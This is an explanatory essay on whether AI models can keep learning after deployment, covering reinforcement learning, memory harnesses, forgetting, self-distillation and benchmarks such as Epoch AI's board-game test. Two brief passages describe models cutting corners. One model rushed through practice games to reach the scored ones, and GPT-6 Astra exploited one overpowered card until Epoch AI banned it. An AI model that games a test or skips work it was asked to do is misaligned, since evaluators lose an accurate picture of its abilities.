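Some abilities require a model to combine skills in a way it has never seen. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model individual operations but gave it no examples of applying one to the result of another. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a different result. Its models had the separate skills and practised on chains of three to five problems, where each problem used the answer to the previous one. Models whose earlier examples had included two-problem chains improved substantially, while the others didn't improve at all.

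Qu's experiments with three small language models suggest how to reconcile these results. Models that could carry out every operation reliably still failed to improve when none of their attempts during training combined the operations correctly, as in the case of eight wrong answers. After training on a modest number of worked examples of the combination, the models sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then improved their performance a great deal. Yuan and colleagues' models presumably found the right combination by chance often enough to start improving.

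Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on the model it starts from. If the model occasionally finds full solutions, training makes them reliable. A model that has all the parts of a solution but never combines them may need a few examples first, and if it lacks the parts, trial and error produces almost nothing to reinforce. In an unfamiliar field, a model probably lacks them. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially rare when a model has not met a domain or style of reasoning before. If developers solve that problem by supplying examples, the model is again learning by imitation.

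Once a model can solve some problems, reinforcement learning can take it beyond the examples it practised on. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied models playing Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and found solutions with unfamiliar structures. A model that had only memorised solutions could not have done this, although every puzzle used the same few arithmetical operations. The models learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) before lopsided ones, and remained weak at expressions nested to the right, such as 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)).

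### Beyond the checker

*SARL* (2026) observes that the success of this training depends heavily on tasks with automatic checkers. Most work has no such checker, so a developer who trains a model on mathematics and code has to hope that it also becomes better at judging a business plan or designing an experiment.

Sutton doubts that such transfer will happen by itself: "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well." He thinks that when networks generalise, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. Raventós and colleagues' small networks are evidence against so broad a claim, but those networks learned a general rule only after training on many different tasks. A developer can't easily create that variety where there is no checker.

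Yue and colleagues' figures show a limit to transfer even between problems of the same kind. In the first 150 steps, success rates rose almost equally on the training problems and the new ones. Over the next 300 steps, they rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones. Part of the early gain probably came from learning simple habits, such as finishing an answer in the required format, which base models often fail to do.

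There is some evidence that reinforcement learning also helps on tasks less similar to those used in training. *TimeThink* (2026) trained a model on basic skills with time series (measurements taken at successive moments). Reinforcement learning raised its average score on causal, inductive and other questions about real-world data from 0.632 to 0.709. On certain tasks that combined several skills, the gain was 0.18, compared with 0.10 on the skills themselves. The paper takes this as evidence that the model learned how to combine them. It may be right, but improving the individual skills can also produce a larger gain on tasks that combine them. If two skills each improve from 80% to 90%, success at a task that needs both rises from 64% to 81%.

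The real-world questions in that test still had answers that an examiner could score. There is little evidence about tasks with no clear answer, partly because the lack of a way to check answers, which prevents training, also makes the results hard to measure. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has speculated that reinforcement learning may even be one reason models do better on tests than in practical work.

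The plant-disease researcher faced such a task when she worked out that one disease was really two. No program could have immediately checked whether she was right. She would have had to predict which orchards would recover if she was, then wait a season or more. Sutton's remedy for distant rewards is temporal-difference learning, the method that trained the Breakout player. He gives the example of founding a company, where the payoff may be ten years away. The founder keeps an estimate of her chances, and any increase in that estimate serves as a reward for the steps that led to it. For this to work in a new field, the estimates have to improve as results come in. A frozen model can predict which orchards will recover, but its weights will stay the same whether the prediction turns out right or wrong.

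## Can a model keep learning after it is deployed?

Patel (2025) began to expect slower progress in AI after spending more than a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for his podcast. He had them tidy up transcripts, pick out clips to post and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, and they stayed at that level. His human editors had become very good by noticing what he and the audience liked, but he found no way to give a model that kind of feedback. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the new versions within a session, its suggestions became useful after about four paragraphs, but the improvement did not carry over to the next session.

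Patel compares this to a way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks this would fail however good the instructions became.

Patel sees models' inability to keep learning after deployment as a major obstacle to AI that can do whole jobs. He thinks people are useful at work more for their ability to learn the details of a job than for their raw intelligence. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with a biologist who had to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a network to do that. Patel argues that nobody would build one training pipeline for the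 way a particular laboratory prepares its slides, and another for its next small task, when a person can learn both on the job. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him to expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years even if progress stopped.

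Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that the difference may be one of degree. He thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He also doubted that learning was usually what held models back. When they failed at programming tasks that take a person three hours, he thought the cause was more often confusion.

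### Notes, retrieval and summaries

A harness can carry experience from one session to the next without changing the model's weights. Suppose a model works for a law firm. After each task, it writes short notes on what it should always know, such as the senior partner's dislike of semicolons, and saves a longer account to a file. The harness puts the short notes into the context window at the start of every session and finds relevant passages from the longer accounts by *retrieval*. Another program turns each stored passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, does the same with the new question, and copies the best-matching passages into the window. If a session grows too long for the window, the model summarizes it and continues from the summary, a process developers call *compaction*.

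Developers can also train a model to manage its own context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a LessWrong post, describes a method called Context-Folding, in which the model does part of a task and then replaces all the steps in its context with a short summary of the result. This cuts the context it needs at any moment to about a tenth.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this approach will be enough. Replying to Patel in his newsletter Interconnects, he argued that continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He sees no need to make language models learn as people do, just as engineers didn't get from the Wright brothers to the Boeing 737 by making aeroplanes more like birds. He thinks models fail at jobs like Patel's largely because nobody gives them the relevant information. Everything he had published in the newsletter came to about 500,000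 tokens, which would fit into an existing model's context window, but he had never tried giving it to one.

Programming is the best example of a model learning a job from its context. Amodei told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that users of Anthropic's coding agent rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. A new programmer may need six months to understand a large program, whereas the model reads the program into its context and starts work. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually complete written record of a job, and that few other jobs have one. Amodei's example shows that some of what we call learning on the job is only reading, but not how much of other jobs could be written down.

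A longer window might make the notes unnecessary. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become worth having, so perhaps a model could just keep those six months in its context, as Patel puts the case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast (2025) that nothing prevents a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, the keys and values for that many words would take up about 44 terabytes, some 300 times as much as the weights, and each user would need a separate store. Developers have ways to compress the keys and values, so the storage needed may not be prohibitive.

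Models also tend to perform worse when contexts get very long. Amodei suggested that this happens when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle, and he called it an engineering problem. But if skill with short contexts doesn't carry over to long ones, Patel sees less reason to expect that training on office tasks will carry over to building a company.

### Why a note may not be a skill

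Summaries lose information, and Patel found that Anthropic's coding agent would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked hard on together because the summary left out the reason for the change. Better summaries could fix that, but Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) makes the stronger claim that even an endless line of his saxophone students, each improving the notes for the next, could never write a text that let a beginner play well on the first try, because at some point the experience has to get into somebody's brain.

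The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Playing the saxophone depends partly on finger and breath control, which is hard to describe in text, and Patel's students are complete beginners. A professional saxophonist taking over a colleague's part an hour before a concert would find the colleague's pencil marks very useful. A leading model reading notes about a legal brief is more like the professional, because it has already learned to write briefs.

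So notes should work well when the model has the skill and lacks only specific facts, and badly when it lacks the skill. Byrnes made the same point with the example of eigenvectors. *Overhang* agrees that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones. The model at the law firm could learn from its notes which judge dislikes long submissions. But if the firm moved into an area of law that nobody had written about, the model would have to relearn that area from its notes in every session.

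### Why networks forget

Updating a model's weights while it is in use would let it build each day on what it had learned the day before. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which happens even in a very small network.

Suppose a network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its first task is to answer 2 for the inputs (1, 1), which it does with both weights at 1. Its second task is to answer 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Because the second input is 0, the second weight doesn't affect the error, so gradient descent changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The network now gets the second task right, but its answer to the first has gone from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and gradient descent would find them if training on the second task also included examples of the first.

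The simplest remedy, called *replay*, is therefore to mix old examples in with the new. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen connects replay to a theory of the brain in which the hippocampus stores an experience quickly and the cortex then learns it gradually, mixed in with other experiences. Replay becomes impractical as past data accumulates. Other methods limit changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

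A popular technique called *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, the addition might be the product of a 1,000 by 8 table and an 8 by 1,000 table, which leaves 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook. The notes can correct a recipe, but it would take an absurd number of them to turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

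### Why networks stop learning

A network that trains for a long time on one task after another can also lose the ability to learn new ones. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024). They trained a network on a long series of small tasks made from ImageNet photographs, carrying its weights over from each task to the next. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy on new pictures fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs.

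Part of the cause was that many neurons had died. A common type of neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. If the sum is negative for every input, small changes to the neuron's weights don't affect the loss, so the slope is zero and gradient descent doesn't change them. The network's weights had also grown large, and the surviving neurons had become less varied in what they detected.

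Freshly initialised networks don't have these problems, so Dohare and colleagues kept a little of that freshness throughout training. Their algorithm, *continual backpropagation*, does ordinary gradient descent but also keeps a score for every neuron:

usefulness = average size of its output × total size of its outgoing weights

A neuron with a typical output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Every so often, the algorithm gives one of the lowest-scoring neurons new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb the network's answers, and it doesn't replace that neuron again for a while, so that it has time to become useful. At a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, the algorithm would replace one neuron in a layer of 1,000 about every hundred steps. With this change, the network kept learning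 well through thousands of tasks.

The picture experiment tested whether the network could learn the next task, not whether it still remembered the earlier ones. Sutton and Javed may be right that the same ideas can solve forgetting, but this experiment isn't evidence for that.

### What large models still lack

Lampinen thinks the field spent too long on forgetting and plasticity, mainly because it studied small networks. Language models go through several very different kinds of training in a row, from predicting web pages to earning rewards for correct proofs. He argues that the method wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Larger networks forget less, partly because different tasks change their weights in unrelated directions. In the two-weight network, for example, if the second task had used the inputs (1, −1), training on it would have raised one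 weight by as much as it lowered the other, and the answer for (1, 1) would have stayed at 2. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, and common techniques such as weight decay, which pulls weights back towards zero, help preserve plasticity.

Size may not solve the problem, since Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. The stages of a language model's training also succeed partly because engineers plan them, mix old material with new and test the result before anyone uses it. A model that learned from whatever it encountered in use would have nobody to do this. Lampinen's argument is therefore good evidence that forgetting is manageable under supervision, but weaker evidence about a model learning without it.

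He thinks the larger gap is in *cumulative learning*. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster because of them, and the new one may improve her understanding of the old ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they don't learn an entirely new domain as efficiently or reliably as one would hope from that training. They can often learn a task in context, but nobody has a general method for making that knowledge available in later contexts.

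This is close to the part of general learning that Byrnes emphasises. A solution would also have to make the model better at acquiring new skills, which a method could fail to do even if it preserved every old skill perfectly. Lampinen sees two possibilities. Combining notes, retrieval and occasional training may be enough once smaller, cheaper models make frequent updates practical. Alternatively, it may be a mistake to divide context so sharply from weights, since changes in the brain's connections last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime.

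### Turning experience into weights

The crudest way to store a day's work in a model's weights is to train the model to predict that day's transcript. Patel objects that nobody gets better at a job by memorising every word spoken at the office. The useful lessons may be a handful of sentences, and the training method has to separate them from the rest of the transcript.

One approach is to have the model write its own study material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called SEAL. The model reads a passage, writes restatements and implications of it, and is briefly fine-tuned on what it wrote. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score becomes the reward for that study material. Reinforcement learning with this reward makes the model better at writing material it can learn from.

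Before any of this training, a model with 7 billion weights correctly answered 32.7% of questions about Wikipedia passages. Fine-tuning it on the passage alone raised that only to 33.5%. Adding study material the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0%, slightly higher than with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But as the model learned one passage after another, it did worse on questions about the earlier ones.

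Here SEAL mostly added facts, and the model already had every concept it needed to understand them. In another experiment, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, which is closer to learning a rule. But Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a second network, once, on many documents, so that the language model needs no fine-tuning at the time of use. This network reads a new document and directly produces a LoRA addition for the language model, which can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context window. In a test that hides one piece of information in a long text, the model retrieved it almost perfectly from texts more than four times as long as its context window. The method quickly stores what a document states, but finding a hidden fact does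 not show that the model can now reason with a concept it previously lacked, and the experiments used small models.

Google's Nested Learning replaces some of the network's frozen layers with a chain of small networks that update at different rates, so that the fast ones can take in new material while the slow ones keep what has lasted. Each small network holds its weights fixed for a stretch of text, then updates them once at the end.

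*Overhang* describes a test in which a model learned to translate two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost the first language when it began the second, but with three levels of updating it kept the first almost as well as if it had never learned the second. Of the results for these methods, this one comes closest to showing that a model can learn new concepts, because translating an unfamiliar language means applying its grammar as well as recalling its words.

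The largest model built this way from the start had 1.3 billion weights, and another experiment modified an existing model with 8 billion. Leading models may have a trillion or more. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". He pointed out that people still supply neatly packaged data, whereas a human-level learner would have to collect its own and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that his design was enough.

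*Self-distillation* builds on the fact that models already learn well within a session. After a week of work for a client, a model might begin a letter with "Dear Anna" 90% of the time, while a fresh copy would write "Dear Ms Kovacs". In the version Patel describes, the fresh copy writes the letter, and the copy with the week's experience in its context gives its own probabilities for each token. Training then moves the fresh copy's probabilities towards those of the experienced copy. The method needs no automatic checker, and a letter of 500 tokens provides 500 corrections instead of one overall score. It also changes the model relatively little, because it trains on text the fresh copy wrote itself.

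Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested a form of this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, putting worked examples in the teaching copy's context. Their models did better on new tasks than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less, and one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. The benefit grew with model size, up to 14 billion weights. The models learned skills as well as facts, but in familiar areas such as using software tools. Distillation also has more trouble replacing an outdated fact than adding a new one.

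Self-distillation can put into the weights only what the model learned in its context, so it can't transfer a concept that the session was too short to form. Repetition might get around this limit. Once one session's lessons are in the weights, the next session starts from a more capable model, which might understand something its predecessor couldn't. Over a few hundred rounds, these small steps might add up to the kind of learning that Byrnes says a frozen model can't do. Errors could also accumulate this way. Three skills in a row, or two languages, are too few to show which would happen.

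### Forecasts and products

Learning from one person's work is harder than learning from everyone's. Patel's example is the coding tool Cursor, whose model for suggesting edits learns from use. It gets more than 400 million requests a day and learns the same thing from all of them, namely which suggestions programmers accept. A week of one user's work may be plenty for a human assistant to learn from, but it is very little data for gradient descent.

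Personal weights are also expensive to run, because a chip normally spreads the cost of fetching weights from memory across many conversations that use the same ones. Patel cites an estimate that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to use its chips efficiently, and suggests that a person with a private set of weights might pay a hundred times as much for the same work. A big company could generate enough traffic to justify its own version. Small additions such as LoRA adapters would be cheaper, if they can hold enough information.

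In July 2025, the host of the Big Technology Podcast put Patel's original argument to Amodei, who replied that there was already "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was easier than it looked. He said that reasoning had also seemed a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until reinforcement learning overcame it. He expected scale "plus a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve continual learning. According to Transformer, his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

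In August 2026, Patel still described models that had to write themselves text files from one session to the next. By early December, no leading developer was known to have announced a general-purpose model that updates its own weights from its work for each user. Deployed models have better notes, longer contexts and better summaries than in 2025, and their weights change when the developer releases a new version. Douglas's forecast therefore looks wrong, unless good notes count as a satisfying solution.

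Amodei's forecast is harder to fault, partly because it was vaguer. In February 2026, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was a good chance of solving the problem in the next year or two, which gives him until early 2028. He has also argued that much could happen without a solution, saying in 2025 that ten million Nobel-level biologists who could never absorb a new textbook would still make a lot of discoveries.

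Patel expected some company to release an early version in 2026 and call it continual learning, but he thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years. He and Amodei have both estimated when AI could do nearly the same job, which is to edit video and, after six months, understand a client's tastes as well as a human editor would. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job that well by 2032. In February 2026, Amodei's hunch, also at about even odds, was one to three years.

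## Do models improve with practice at an unfamiliar task?

Patel and Byrnes doubt that a deployed model can learn much from its work while its weights stay fixed. Experimenters can test this by giving a model a series of related problems and measuring its *learning gain*, which is how much better it does with its earlier experience of the task than without it. This is a better measure than the model's scores alone. Scores may rise because the later problems are easier, and a model that does well throughout may have had the skill from the start.

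### Problems that share a hidden pattern

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks built around this comparison. Each task is a series of 12 to 120 problems that share a pattern nobody tells the model about. The pattern is specific to the task, so the model should not know it from pretraining. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that practice ought to help.

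In one task, the model answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews, such as how many verified purchases there were in electronics. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer, and a correct answer scores more the fewer it uses. A correct answer after three queries scores 0.8, and a wrong answer scores 0. The tables and columns have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. A model that has already worked out that "g2_reviews" holds the electronics reviews and that "vrf" marks a verified purchase can count the verified electronics purchases with one query, while a model new to the database needs two or three. After question 20, the database changes, so some of what the model has learned is now wrong. For example, one table is renamed, and a new price column appears beside the old one.

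To compare tasks with different scoring systems, Asawa and colleagues calculate

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

using average scores. Suppose a system averages 0.40 when it starts fresh on every problem and 0.55 when it remembers the earlier ones, and the maximum is 1.0. Its experience was worth 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, which is a gain of 25%. Dividing by the room for improvement means that a system with a high starting score doesn't look like a poor learner merely because it had little left to gain. A negative gain means that experience made the system worse.

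### A gain of a quarter

The best system reached an average gain of 25.4%. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026, with the full history of its work in the context window. Applying the formula to the published totals gives its gain in each task:

| Task | What a learner could discover | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast furniture sales in three cities | How fast demand grows for each kind of product in each city | 71% |
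| Answer questions about a database | What the tables and columns mean | 25% |
| Map the channels in use on a radio band | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Fix bugs in two software projects | Where things are in the code and how to test them | 23% |
| Estimate survival from studies of an invented disease | Which traits affect survival in every study | 7% |
| Play poker against opponents with fixed strategies | How each opponent bets | 3% |

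Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the total gain, and much of that may come from record-keeping. Each year the model receives the past year's sales for just one of the three shops, and the company discards older data. A system that keeps its old files has far more data to forecast from than one that starts again each year. In Byrnes's terms, most of that data is information that could go in a notebook.

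The gains in the last two rows are small enough to be noise. In these tasks, the model has to form an idea of something it can't look up, such as when an opponent will fold, or why the patients in one study die sooner than those in another. The small gains fit Byrnes's view that frozen models are better at storing facts than at forming concepts, but two tasks are weak evidence for it. The disease task also gives the model no feedback on its estimates, so people might do badly at it too.

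The maximum score in the database task requires answering every question correctly without a single query, including the first question about a database the system has never seen. No learner could do that except by luck, so 25% isn't a quarter of what a good learner could achieve. No human results are available for comparison yet, although *Continual Learning Bench*, a page kept by Snorkel AI, which helped build the test, mentions work on human baselines for some tasks.

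The models also made mistakes that an attentive beginner would probably avoid. In the sales task, one agent had just scored 0.945 when it decided that its forecasts for New York had been too high. It then predicted sales of about 228 king-size bed frames in each of the next five years. The following year it decided that this had been too low, and forecast sales rising from 321 to 580. It was reacting to the latest result and ignoring the long-term trend it had seen.

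By its fifteenth study in the disease task, one agent had relevant evidence from earlier studies in its notes. The new study lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent decided that those groups "don't apply here" and gave all 28 the same estimates, which earned it almost nothing.

### Full histories and condensed notes

Asawa and colleagues also tested harnesses that manage a model's memory. With GPT-5.4, plain context gave a gain of 20.1%, compared with 7.8% for a notepad that the model rewrote as it went and 8.6% for ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons. ACE also cost more than three times as much as plain context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gained less with a notepad (18.2%) than with its full history (25.4%).

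They conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but that is too broad. With GPT-5.4, Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, gained 20.2%, tying with plain context. Mem0 leads by 22.4% to 18.9% on Snorkel AI's later leaderboard, which gives somewhat different scores for the same systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than without one.

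Condensed notes can make a model perform much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands of poker when it had no memory of earlier hands, but only 115 with a notepad. Yet the same model with the same kind of notepad had the largest gain of any system in sales forecasting. Asawa and colleagues say memory systems produce false generalisations and outdated beliefs. Both could easily arise in poker, since the opponent changes four times. A model that has written down "never folds" may keep relying on that note after the opponent has changed, whereas a model with the full history can look at the recent hands again.

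These tasks are short enough for a model to keep the full history. A model working for years would probably have to rely on summaries and notes, which did worse on these tasks.

### Thirty plays of a board game

Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems in late 2026, so it can't show whether newer models learn better. The best record of change over time comes from one little-known card game, Earthborne Rangers, in which the player explores a wilderness. The research group Epoch AI chose it because models were unlikely to have memorised it in training, and because it requires long-term planning but little spatial reasoning. The part Epoch AI uses has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours.

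Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results. Models played the game 10 or 30 times, with the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes and told them that only the last fifth of their plays would count, so they could use the rest to experiment. Over 30 plays, their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. The 2026 models scored higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

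Much of the trouble came from a feature of the game called fatigue. The player starts each day with a deck of 24 cards, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Threats that the player fails to deal with remove extra cards. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round this way, random play lost 3.5, and both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1. Epoch AI's figures for the length of a day fit a simple formula, in which the deck also loses one card every round regardless:

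rounds in a day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

This leaves 15 rounds for pursuing objectives for the expert, 5.3 for random play and 7.7 for the two models. By that measure the models were only a quarter of the way from random play to expert play, though they were about halfway when judged by fatigue.

The models also experimented too little. Players choose their own decks, and Epoch AI estimates that the best deck can score twice as much as the worst. There are 32 basic types of deck, but every model spent at least half of its practice on one of them, and some never tried another. Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than Opus 4.1, its predecessor from a year before. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four practice games as quickly as it could to reach the games that counted.

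Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that an experienced player could think of. They completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives than without it. That is a modest improvement given how much help the guide offered, so poor note-taking can't have been the whole problem. The models also had trouble turning good advice into good play, as Patel's saxophone students would. Epoch AI later wrote a guide that recommended a particular deck and gave step-by-step instructions, which had a larger effect because the models could follow specific instructions more easily than they could apply general advice.

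### Human players and an outside audit

One expert's result is weak evidence of how quickly people learn the game, so Epoch AI had 15 people play it between mid-July and mid-August 2026. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI's page about the benchmark, which it keeps up to date, describes the test. The players came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and their experience of games varied. They each had up to ten plays, the last two of which counted, and used a text interface much like the models'. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives, which it labelled "better than AI", and a 50% bonus for reaching 15. Two people dropped out. The best player completed all 21 objectives.

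Epoch AI hired the auditing firm Generality Labs to look for faults in the benchmark. The auditors praised it as a game but were less satisfied with it as a test of learning. A model could carry lessons forward only in its notes and in the summaries made during compaction. The auditors thought this set-up kept the models from showing their full ability. They found that agents left contradictions in their notes and wrote down anecdotes instead of long-term strategies.

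The auditors recommended making the models reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each summary. Epoch AI declined because it wants to know whether a model will organise its notes and cope with summaries unprompted. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance raised the same difficulty. The auditors are right if the aim is to find out what a model could learn under the best conditions. Epoch AI's choice is better for predicting how the model will perform when a company uses it without such help. Someone who has to be reminded to correct their own notes is also, to that extent, a worse learner.

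Scores also depend heavily on when a model summarises its context. In August, Epoch AI compared summarising at 250,000 tokens with waiting until the context window was nearly full. With early summaries, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better, or almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse. Claude Opus 4.8 also did better with early summaries, and the July report had used them, so their timing probably doesn't explain the flat scores.

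The auditors also suggested testing models with their notes or summaries turned off, to see how much these helped. Epoch AI thought the game would be impractical without them, but it had already introduced a measure with a similar purpose, called the learning score. This subtracts a model's best score in a run of only two plays from its best score in the last two plays of a long run. If a model completes 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it, its learning score is 3. At the time of the audit, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero.

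### One powerful card

Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October 2026 that Astra had scored perfectly in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty, including fatigue and slow travel, but earlier models had used it without discovering how strong it was. Epoch AI banned the card in September, arguing that the benchmark should measure learning in general rather than whether a model can find "one weird trick".

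Astra's perfect score doesn't show that it learned from practice, since it might have recognised the card's power when it first read the card list. Finding the best strategy in a game is still a real achievement, and the best human player had used the same card, so one could object that Epoch AI changed the rules as soon as a model won. Epoch AI tested several other leading models with and without the card and found no significant difference in their scores, so the ban seems to have barely affected comparisons with earlier models. It also reports that, since Astra's release, leading models have averaged above the median human player and occasionally matched the best one.

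### Learning scores since October

By October 2026, the learning scores had risen too. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten plays than with two, while other leading models completed between 2 and 3 more. Epoch AI says more capable models take better notes.

Ou's later analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten plays. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result for Opus 5.5, unless that result came from one of Epoch AI's side experiments, which allow the banned card or let a model delegate games to several subagents.

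Models improved almost as much as humans, which is striking given that they had shown no improvement in July. But the human and model scores are not quite the same measure. Nobody can erase a person's memory and have them start again, so Epoch AI compared each person's last two plays with their first two. People knew that the early plays wouldn't count and may have spent them exploring, which would make their improvement look larger than it was. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much, because it reviewed the games and found nobody treating the early plays as throwaways.

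Other differences could make people look like slower learners than they are. Some players already knew the game, so they had less to learn, and anyone could stop before the tenth play. The sample was also small, with only thirteen people from the researchers' own circles. It is safer to conclude that the best models now learn this game at a broadly human rate than to say who is ahead.

The models and the people played about the same number of times, so at least in this game the models' success doesn't depend on far more practice than a person gets. The models had read vastly more than any person before they started, and developers may have trained them on similar games since July. But familiarity with such games should raise a model's score after two plays as well as after ten, so it wouldn't by itself produce a larger gain from practice. Training a model to take better notes would produce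 a larger gain, and that would count as a success for the mainstream method.

### Experience, luck and unfinished work

A rising trend in a single game could be specific to that game. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, tests agents on 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work, optimisation and games. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours, and they can submit their work for marking along the way and use the results to improve it.

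A model's best score so far can only go up, and repeated attempts would raise it by luck alone. To measure how much luck contributes, the Seed team ran Claude Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. One continuous run, which kept all its files and feedback, averaged 43.0 points out of 100. The best of six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from nothing, averaged 36.1. Keeping the earlier experience therefore added about seven points. Some of that gain may have come from saved work, because an agent that starts again also loses its half-finished program.

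The team also compared older and newer models on 18 tasks where their first attempts were about equally good. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved its work over two hours roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025. Across the leading models, this improvement, which the team calls learning speed, doubled about every three months. Newer models did turn a larger share of their submissions into improvements, but a model that starts out better at finding faults will also improve its work faster, even if its first attempt is no better than an older model's. The trend is strong evidence that models are getting better at using feedback within a task, but weaker evidence that they are getting better at learning new skills.

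Averaged over many tasks, progress followed a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

score = ceiling / (1 + (*h* / *t*)^β)

where *t* is the time spent, *h* is the time it takes to reach half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. If *h* is one hour and β is 1, an agent reaches 67% of its ceiling after two hours, 80% after four and 92% after twelve. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second hour and the fourth, but only 1.5 between the eighth and the twelfth. People level off at a single task too. They also carry what they have learned to the next one, and EdgeBench doesn't test that, because every task starts afresh.

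Continual Learning Bench comes a little closer. Its tasks change partway through, such as when the database is reorganised or a new poker opponent joins. Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first problem after each change, when a system has only its older experience to draw on. GPT-5.4 with plain context gained almost nothing on that problem, but did well on later ones once it had seen the new conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained the most on that first problem, but adapted more slowly afterwards.

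## What have the ARC tests of learning new rules shown?

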